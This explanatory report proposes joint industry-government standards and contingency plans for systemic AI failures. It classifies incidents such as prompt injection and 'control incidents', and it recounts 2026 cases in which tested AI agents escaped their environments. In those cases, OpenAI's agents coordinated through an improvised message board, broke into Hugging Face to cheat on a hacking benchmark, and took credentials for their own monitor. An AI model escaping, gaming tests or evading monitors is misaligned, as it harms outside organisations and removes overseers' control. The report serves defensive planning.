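# Joint industry and government standards and contingency plans for systemic AI failures

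## What a systemic AI failure is and who can act on it

A systemic AI failure is a failure of an AI system, or of several systems that share a component, that disrupts many organisations or essential services at once. The shared component might be a model, a data centre or a piece of software. Private companies own most of these components, and they hold the logs of what happened and the controls that can stop the failure. Governments have legal authority, intelligence about attackers, and a duty to protect people who have never dealt with an AI company. Joint standards and contingency plans are advance agreements on what each side will do when such a failure occurs.

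Interest in systemic AI failures has grown with dependence on a few suppliers. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an industry in which a handful of companies attract hundreds of billions of dollars while power grids, transport and communications networks come to rely on their products. Data centres in turn need electricity, water and telecommunications. Pendleton and his co-authors also expect AI to displace staff, which would leave fewer people able to take over manually. The harm from a failure depends on where it occurs. They suggest that a failure at a bank might trigger a needless fraud alert for a customer, while one at a utility might cut off power. This comparison somewhat understates the risk at banks, since a fault in a model that many of them share could do much more damage.

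### Three types of failure

The most ordinary type of systemic AI failure is a fault or outage in something that many services share. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within the same few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43 Pacific time and was fixed by about 8:17. Anthropic reported an infrastructure problem whose effects ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

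SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). AI companies can rent data centres from one another, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) put the rent for that one site at $1.25 billion a month. Because of such arrangements, overlapping outages could have a shared cause. Xinhua found no public confirmation of one, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* rules out neither coincidence nor a hidden dependency.

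The episode was mild for a systemic failure. The reports describe people unable to reach a chatbot or a coding tool, and mention no interruption to an essential service. But a company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have found both failing that morning, with no way to learn whether this might happen again.

Such a fault can have a trivial cause. In November 2026, a routine change took Microsoft's cloud office services down worldwide for about a day, as Roda recounts in *When nobody checks the work*. Another routine change led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt every departing flight in the country for more than four hours. Nobody has linked either failure to AI, but both are relevant because, as with the faulty CrowdStrike security update of 2024, existing safeguards neither caught a small change nor stopped its effects from spreading.

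A large attack can target AI systems or use them as tools. An attacker who tampers with a widely used model or dataset may affect every organisation that builds on it. An attacker can also use an intact AI system against others. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives the example of a state that uses several accounts with one AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. The victims need not use AI. Each victim would see a single break-in, while the provider would see several customers asking for help with code. An intelligence agency might recognise the group behind the attacks without knowing about the accounts.

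Loss of control is the rarest type and the hardest to plan for. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. He divides the cases where control could be regained into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, and accidental ones, which require no such opposition. For example, many AI agents (systems that carry out actions towards a goal with little supervision) might compete for energy or for cash in financial markets and exhaust the supply before a human could intervene. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, automatic interruptions like the trading halts on stock exchanges, because the problem ends once the systems stop interacting.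 For adversarial cases, where the system adapts, he proposes deliberate measures that escalate step by step. He argues from scenarios rather than actual cases, so his scheme is more useful for identifying what planners should consider than for showing what works.

Researchers disagree on how severe an event must be to count as a loss of control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) uses a wider definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. A plan based on the narrow definition would start too late, because it would wait until regaining control had become extremely costly. Planners therefore need separate names for smaller and earlier events.

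### How US agencies classify incidents

In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, proposed two working categories of AI incident, those in which AI is attacked and those in which AI causes harm.

- An *AI cybersecurity incident* is an event that unlawfully endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of information held on any of them. Examples are model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that the AI system will read.
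- An *AI-induced incident* is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without any such compromise. Criminal use belongs here, as do hallucinations and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

An AI incident occurs when an attack on an AI system, its misuse or a malfunction causes harm or an immediate risk of harm. These categories describe an incident's cause. Whether it is also a systemic failure depends on how far it spreads. A routine configuration error may stop a thousand firms within hours, while the theft of a model may disrupt nobody for months.

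Neither category singles out an agent that exceeds its limits with no attacker involved. That gap became pressing after the July 2026 escape from an AI test environment. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) filled it in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). (Since autumn 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI.) In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident doesn't have to harm an outsider. It doesn't have to involve hacking either, so an agent that moves machinery or money without authority also qualifies.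 A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

If a company sets an agent to test a copy of its payroll system and the agent uses a leftover password to enter the real one, that is a control incident. If the password had expired and the login failed, it would be a near-miss, and the company would still learn that its test environment was connected to the real system.

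Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital's agent reads an email containing an attacker's hidden order to forward patient records, and obeys it. In the agencies' definition of a control incident, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The attacker directed this one, so the agencies would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, even though the agent broke the hospital's rules and nobody at the hospital wanted the result. Under NIST's May categories, it is an attack on AI.

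The ruling affects what responders do. After an injection, they need to find the attacker and close the channel the instruction came through; after a true control incident, they need to examine the agent and the limits around it. But in the first hour they may not know which they are facing, and an incident could be both. For example, the hospital's agent might follow an injected instruction, meet a blocked connection, and then use a doctor's credentials to get round it without being told to. A plan should therefore start from what people can observe, such as records being sent outside the hospital, and classify the incident later.

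### Who holds which information and powers

Six kinds of organisation have a part in a systemic failure. Their exact legal powers vary by country and sector, but the general division is fairly stable.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trains and runs the model) | Model logs, error rates, activity on customer accounts | Block an account, withdraw an agent's tools, restore an earlier version, take the model offline |
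| Cloud provider | Faults in power, network and hardware; unusual loads on its machines | Cut network access, stop machines, move work to another site |
| Operator of essential services, such as a hospital or grid company | Which of its processes use the model, and who suffers when they stop | Disconnect the system and switch to a fallback: a manual process, an older system or a second supplier |
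| Regulator | Reports from all the firms it supervises | Demand information and issue binding orders, within its statute |
| Security agency | Intelligence on attackers, some of it secret | Warn targets, identify the attacker, disrupt the attack |
| Emergency manager | The state of hospitals, power and transport across a region | Set priorities, move staff and supplies, instruct the public |

A developer acting alone can take a model offline quickly, but it may not know that an ambulance service depends on that model. In that case, the shutdown causes the damage that the fault had not yet caused. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production systems, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Only the operators can answer these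 questions, each for its own systems.

The developer's switches also do not work on copies of a model that other people have downloaded, or on a competitor's agents. For a severe accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher lists regulatory emergency shutdowns, the division of a national network into segments, and emergency controls on computing power, none of which a company can order.

A government acting alone, by contrast, may have the power to intervene but lack the information to use it. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited checking by independent evaluators. An official with full legal authority may therefore not know that there is anything to shut down, let alone which account or data centre is involved. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency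 response, so even a well-informed official would have to improvise the decision. Public powers also tend to be broad, like the FAA's power to stop every departure in the country. Stopping one faulty agent while leaving ten thousand others running takes the developer's knowledge and tools.

Companies already pool some of what they know without the state through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of AI developers with a mandate to set up secure channels for news of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Such channels could well have helped on 3 September, when determining whether there was a common cause depended on records held by three competitors. But they would not have given a hospital instructions, and a company could still have kept its records private. A regulator with the right powers can require companies to share their records, provided that it knows what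 to ask for.

### Standards, protocols and contingency plans

People use the terms "standard", "protocol" and "contingency plan" loosely, and a planner who confuses them can end up with many documents and no plan. A standard is a requirement that holds all the time, for instance that a developer can stop any agent within a set number of minutes and keeps logs of what the agent did. A standard is joint when it works only if companies and authorities each do a defined part. For example, a duty to notify the government achieves little unless an official is there to take the call. A protocol is the fixed procedure for one task between parties, such as which number the developer calls, how the official confirms who is calling, and what the first message contains. A contingency plan sets out who does what when a defined failure occurs, including who decides and which observable conditions, called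 triggers, start each step. If an agent enters a hospital's network, the developer might stop it while the hospital switches to paper records and the emergency manager diverts ambulances. The plan relies on both the standard and the protocol, and it fails if either is missing.

FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that are also often confused. Information sharing is continuous, flows in many directions and serves prevention. Reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, within a set time after an incident. Response happens in real time and aims to contain and repair the damage. The slides warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond, which is sound advice for legislatures. They also warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This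 second warning reflects the interests of developers, who would have to meet the deadlines. An emergency manager would usually prefer a rough report immediately to a careful one days later.

NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their ten voluntary practices in a cycle of five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparation includes technical limits on agents and drills for staff. Detection means watching for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. In the response stage, an organisation preserves evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity, and in recovery it verifies that containment holds before letting agents resume. Reporting means informing affected parties, the government and the public. Reporting is listed last, but the agencies want organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident, and a hospital that relies on a failing model needs to know about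 the failure before the final stage.

The agencies wrote the cycle mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so it usually covers one company handling one incident. In a systemic failure, several organisations go through the stages at the same time but at different speeds. The developer may have recovered while hospitals are still responding, and a regulator may detect a problem from scattered reports when no single company has noticed it.

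## What the 2026 escapes from AI test environments showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also broken into outside companies during tests. These were not systemic failures, but they are the best evidence so far on coordination, because in each case the developer had the records of what its agents did, while another company suffered the effects.

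Developers run such tests before releasing a model to find out how well it can attack computer systems. To measure its full ability, they switch off some of the usual safeguards and rely on isolating the model instead. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, but they appear to have done so to get material that would help them cheat on the test.

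### The July incident day by day

The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The first signs came in May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were leaving one another messages on an internal service and using it to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

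Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the same service and knocked it out. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had seen it in June.

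By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts, but it could have done so sooner. Several of its monitoring systems had picked up signs of the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the alerts' severity ratings stayed too low, so staff did not connect them while the attack was running. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access.

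On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, that the company did not know which model was responsible, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the test at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.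 The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

Finding every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

Published accounts differ on some of these dates. Fortune (2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 20 July, which leaves out the customer enquiry three days earlier. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack starts on 9 July rather than 8 July because it covers only the actions the company could recover. The date of the report to law enforcement is less certain. Reuters named the FBI as the recipient, but the FBI would not comment (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face must have made the report by 16 July, since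 its disclosure on that date mentions it. At that point the authorities did not know who the attacker was, and OpenAI, which could have identified it, had not yet made the connection.

### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face's investigators first gave the logs, which held more than 17,000 recorded actions, to commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The team ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs stayed there.

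Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model of this kind before they need it. The alternative is to ask a developer to relax its safeguards for approved investigators. OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted cyber defenders only after the attack was over. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, argues that defenders can use a tested model as a fallback but not such an exception process. That is surely right for the first few hours, when approval might come too late. In a systemic failure, the commercial model might also be offline, as three were on the morning of 3 September, or it might be the cause of the failure, in which case investigators would be sending their evidence to the company under investigation.

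A local model needs suitable hardware and people who can run it, and many hospitals have neither. A joint plan could name a security firm or public agency to analyze attack logs for them. It could also have developers approve named responders in advance. Either arrangement needs a trial with realistic logs, since a model that answers ordinary security questions may still refuse to analyze them.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

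OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July. The company stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. In the most serious, a model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model released code that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company the model had no information about.

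Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, had left the connection open. Both companies relied on internet access being blocked, but neither had checked that it was.

Irregular had also been testing for Meta, and told Reuters that Meta's incident came from exactly the same fault (The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Google's incidents happened in another test run by Irregular, and *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes them to the testing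 partner's misconfiguration. Google's incidents became public about four months later, when the Wall Street Journal reported them (TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026).

| Developer | Outside organisations affected | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services | 8–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
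| Anthropic | Three | From April | 30 July |
| Meta | One | By early August | Early August |
| Google | Three | May | September |

Irregular's test environment was therefore the kind of shared component that makes systemic failures possible. A fault there affected at least two rival developers, and Irregular was best placed to warn all its customers once it knew. Anthropic notified it on 27 July. According to CyberScoop, an OpenAI model was involved in an incident during another of Irregular's tests two days later. Whether or not the cause was the same, a joint standard could require a supplier to alert every customer and suspend similar tests as soon as one customer reports an escape.

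The UK's AI Security Institute found further cases in its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and is now adding network controls and real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess, but victims can easily miss such an intrusion, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

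### Where coordination broke down

OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not recognise how serious the misbehaviour was. Strange network activity may not look alarming during a hacking test. Under the definitions that US agencies published in October, the behaviour behind the June alert would probably count as a control incident, or at least a near-miss. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A plan can help by listing observable behaviour that counts as an incident, such as agents passing messages through a channel nobody gave them.

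OpenAI and Hugging Face were both already concerned when they were in touch on 17 July, but they took three more days to find the connection. If Hugging Face had already come across the OpenAI server name by then, a routine exchange of server names and stolen credentials could have revealed the connection at once. A protocol could require that exchange whenever a developer contacts a victim, even if neither suspects the other. Anthropic had a more basic difficulty in reaching those affected. It identified its incidents on a Friday, notified the affected organisations on the Monday, and was still trying to reach one of them when it published its findings on the Thursday. Without better channels, the companies relied heavily on public announcements. Hugging Face's announcement led to OpenAI's enquiry, and OpenAI's led to Anthropic's review.

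Escalation failed inside OpenAI, where different people saw signs in May, June and early July but those in charge did not learn of them all. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) also includes a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier and were ignored. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models' written reasoning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert did reach responders, who let the test continue, so the rule that staff pause when in doubt is the more valuable change.

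On 27 June, the decision whether to stop the test rested on the advice of on-call staff. OpenAI now intends to specify who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. Under the agencies' October guidance, executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause and resume. Neither change gives anyone outside the company a say in these decisions, and the published accounts mention no public authority taking part in the decision to resume on 7 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not have required OpenAI to report the escape, because the bill's reporting duty excludes events during structured testing.

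### What the incidents leave untested

None of the reported escapes disrupted an essential service on a national scale. The agents accessed no Hugging Face customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems, but did not claim that any model had done so.

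The incidents therefore provide no evidence on whether a hospital could switch to paper records in time, or whether a regulator would order the right shutdown. They also give little reassurance about how much damage such agents could do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that the agents sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker with the same access who wanted to cause harm could have run those commands for real.

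Coordination was also easier than it might be in a larger failure. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had expert staff, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. Schneier on Security suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In a systemic failure, a developer might have to coordinate with hundreds of victims at once, many without AI specialists and some in countries whose governments suspect an attack.

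## Choosing the security, monitoring and control standards that need both sides

OpenAI could have prevented much of the July incident on its own, for instance by keeping its agents off a shared internal service. But neither company alone could match the server name Hugging Face had found to the alerts inside OpenAI. Planners need to separate problems a company can fix alone from those that require cooperation, because joint standards take time to negotiate and a company that needs an official's help for every safeguard will be slower to put safeguards in place.

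### A test for joint standards

The following test is a new proposal made here, not one taken from an agency or a published framework. It asks three questions about a proposed requirement:

1. Does the harm fall mainly on people outside the company that would have to prevent it?
2. Does the party that sees the problem lack the power to stop it?
3. Does compliance need secret intelligence or legal permission?

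A standard should be joint if the answer to the first question and at least one of the others is yes. Harm to outsiders gives the authorities a reason to take part, since a company may underinvest in preventing losses it will not bear. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. The second and third questions establish whether the authorities can contribute something the company lacks. The second has an exception, because two companies with a contract can often solve the problem between themselves. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, could have agreed which of them would check that the test environment had no internet access. The exception does not cover strangers whom an agent attacks, because they have no such contract.

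Background checks on staff who can copy a valuable model need both industry and government. If a spy copies the model, the victims may be hospitals and grid companies that a foreign state later attacks with it. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant works for that state, but the developer does the hiring and cannot read secret files. Employment law may also forbid some of the questions the developer would want to ask. Nevo suggests that the law may need exceptions for these checks, with US nuclear regulation as a precedent.

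A rule that agents may reach only the systems they need for their task does not need to be a joint standard. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this rule, and also advise developers to use infrastructure once and then discard it where possible. A developer that neglects such measures can harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. But the developer runs the network, can see what its agents connect to, and needs nobody's permission to disconnect them. A legislature might still make the rule compulsory, but that would be ordinary regulation, and the authorities would only have to enforce it.

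Planners should be reluctant to rely on secrecy even when the third answer is yes. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a US executive order of June 2026 instructed an NSA-led group to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to thirty days' access to models before release. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), a classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models the scheme covers. Developers without access to the benchmark cannot tell where the threshold is, and the public cannot check whether officials apply it evenly. Industry and government can keep the intelligence behind a joint standard secret and still publish the duty, the deadline and the test of compliance.

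### Security: protecting model weights from states

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot switch the stolen copy off. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Those prices are old, but they show how much a thief saves by not having to train the model.

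RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

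At Level 3, few people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At Level 5, weights not in use for customers stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody approaches the equipment unsupervised. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at Level 3 to four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5.

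RAND judged in 2024 that Level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Developers cannot buy all of this help, since commercial testers cannot fully imitate a foreign intelligence service. Nevo therefore proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and an insider's credentials. Nevo also wants government-owned data centres secure enough for Level 5, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The tests would be much easier to write into a standard than the data centres.

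Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have written a first draft of what Level 5 would require. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in enclaves, which are isolated areas of an already isolated network that run only approved, digitally signed software. A physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if other defences failed. If an enclave could send out only one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, giving staff time to notice. The same limit might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft also includes five grades of staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private company could feasibly achieve, but leave open whether it is strong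 enough.

The draft lacks measures specific to AI systems that try to copy themselves or sabotage research, which is a serious omission after July. Many of the defences against spies would also help against such systems, and the October guidance partly fills the gap by asking organisations to find and restrict any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

Experts also disagree about how much security the higher levels would provide. Some experts RAND interviewed thought Level 3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A standard should therefore include a test of whether attackers can get in, because a list of installed measures can't establish that.

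The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly Level 3 in 2026. Developers do not publish their level, so this is an outsider's estimate, and events that year raise doubts about it. In April, unauthorised people reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. This is not the same as copying the model's weights, but a developer at Level 3 should hold its suppliers to its own security standard. Public commitments have also been weak. In 2025, Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The post *AI companies aren't planning to secure* criticised Anthropic for excluding some insiders from the attackers its security standard covered. Outside attackers can often take over an insider's account,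 so this exclusion may be much wider than it looks.

A reasonable minimum would be full compliance with Level 3 for every model whose theft could endanger outsiders, with a dated plan for Levels 4 and 5. The plan is needed before the danger is obvious, because secure buildings and chips take years to produce. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate Level 5 within six months of deciding to. Under the standard, the developer would keep an inventory of every copy of the weights, limit access and report suspected theft. The government would warn the developer of specific threats, vet staff in the most sensitive posts and provide a team to test the defenses. The developer would pass if the team, given an insider's credentials, could not steal the weights, or if staff caught the team before it had a complete copy.

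Such protection usually fails because of a forgotten copy. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can defeat an otherwise secure system, and *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, mentions weights stored on researchers' own laptops. Even if the files are perfectly protected, a rival can still train its own model on a better model's answers (distillation) or steal the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee could pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation.

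Cost is a fair objection, especially for small developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. It recommends requirements in proportion to each firm's risk and capacity, and warns that strict rules could keep small firms out. But exempting small firms would be a mistake, because spies will want a dangerous model whatever the size of its developer. The government could instead provide free vetting and attack tests to firms below a certain revenue. Large developers might also benefit from a common rule, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that spend less.

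### Monitoring: what each side should log, keep and share

Organisations do not yet agree on what an AI agent's logs should contain. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 submissions to NIST on the subject. Many submitters describe continuous monitoring as essential, but several point out that logging standards remain underdeveloped. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures with existing standards and found no detailed standard for some important ones, including monitoring who interacts with model weights.

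The division below would be enough to trace most escapes. The details are suggestions, and a planner could start with fewer.

| Party | What it logs | What it shares when someone suspects an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Each agent's identity, instructions, tools, credentials and outside connections; every change to its limits | Addresses of the systems its agents used, credentials they took, suspicious accounts |
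| Cloud provider | Which customer controlled each machine and when; network connections; unusual loads | Whether a given address belonged to a developer's systems; unexplained activity on that developer's machines |
| Authority | Reports received, warnings sent, and matches between them | Declassified signs of an attack; notice of a match to both parties |

All three should keep these records for at least a year, since some of the 2026 escapes were discovered only months later. The authority's log matters because a victim may not know whom to ask. When Hugging Face could not identify the model that had attacked it, an official could have asked every large developer the same afternoon.

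Victims also need shared indicators for recognising an agent's activity. The July incident suggests several behavioural ones, such as thousands of actions in a few days, messages that agents leave for one another in files, and searches for the answers to a test. None is conclusive, since a criminal can also use an agent, and none identifies the developer. Addresses and credentials are more useful for that. Many of the companies that wrote to NIST want to give each agent a verifiable digital identity that its operator can revoke within seconds. This would help with agents that behave normally, but an escaped agent may be using somebody else's credentials, so investigators would still need the behavioural signs.

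Agent identity also shows how a standard can favour particular companies. Several firms are promoting their own designs, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that everybody else will have to build on whichever design NIST chooses. For now, they see little danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, because the submissions come from many kinds of company and no group dominates. Making the standard voluntary would not remove the problem, because courts could use it to judge negligence, and insurers and government buyers could insist on it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly suggests that the voluntary review of models before release could favour the largest developers. A safer standard would specify what information a record must contain and let companies choose how to produce it.

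A developer also needs evidence that its monitors work. Chris Painter, the president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch the models they are testing, because there is too much data for people to read (reported by Johnson). The agencies caution against relying on AI alone. One reason is that a monitor can become a target, as when OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool in July. Another is that an alert only helps if somebody acts on it.

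An independent tester could check both by planting forbidden but harmless actions among an agent's ordinary work. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted actions, but only 40 are reported within half an hour to a person with authority to stop the agent. The developer might advertise a detection rate of 90%, but the rate that matters in an emergency is 40%. Only the second figure would have revealed OpenAI's problem in June, when an alert reached responders but the test continued.

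Critics quoted by Johnson object that Anthropic and OpenAI depend for testing on a few small organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, rather than established security firms. A joint team makes sense, because the small organisations probably know more than the security firms about how models misbehave but less about break-ins. It matters more that the developer doesn't choose the date or the planted actions, and that no tester audits an environment it runs itself, as Irregular's misconfigured environment shows.

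Privacy is a strong argument against sharing whole logs. People give AI systems medical records and private letters, and a broad duty to share could let the state avoid the usual limits on its search powers. The indicators in the table avoid most of this risk, since a server name or a stolen password can identify an intrusion without revealing what any customer wrote. Companies would keep the contents of the logs and release them only through legal process. Even an internet address can sometimes identify a person, so the law should also let the authority use shared data only for the incident in question.

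Companies have their own worries about trade secrets and legal liability. Meserole (2026), who runs the FMF, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. Meserole also asked when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. Only the government can meet these reasonable requests, but they don't justify withholding the address of a machine used in an attack.

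A joint standard could be quite narrow, because more sharing does not always help. Mitch and colleagues found that companies hardly used several information-sharing platforms set up by government, and that the number of agencies to contact confused some interviewees. Under the standard, a developer that receives a server name, address or credential from a verified victim would have an hour to say whether it belongs to one of the developer's agents. The authority would run a single contact point, confirm who the victim is and forward the query. To test this, an approved tester could run an agent against a consenting organisation, give that organisation the traces, and time the developer's answer.

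The usual failure would be that two sets of good logs cannot be compared because the organisations used different clocks or names, or because the person answering the query doesn't know about a test elsewhere in their own organisation. OpenAI would have had that last problem on 17 July.

### Control: proving that a system can be stopped

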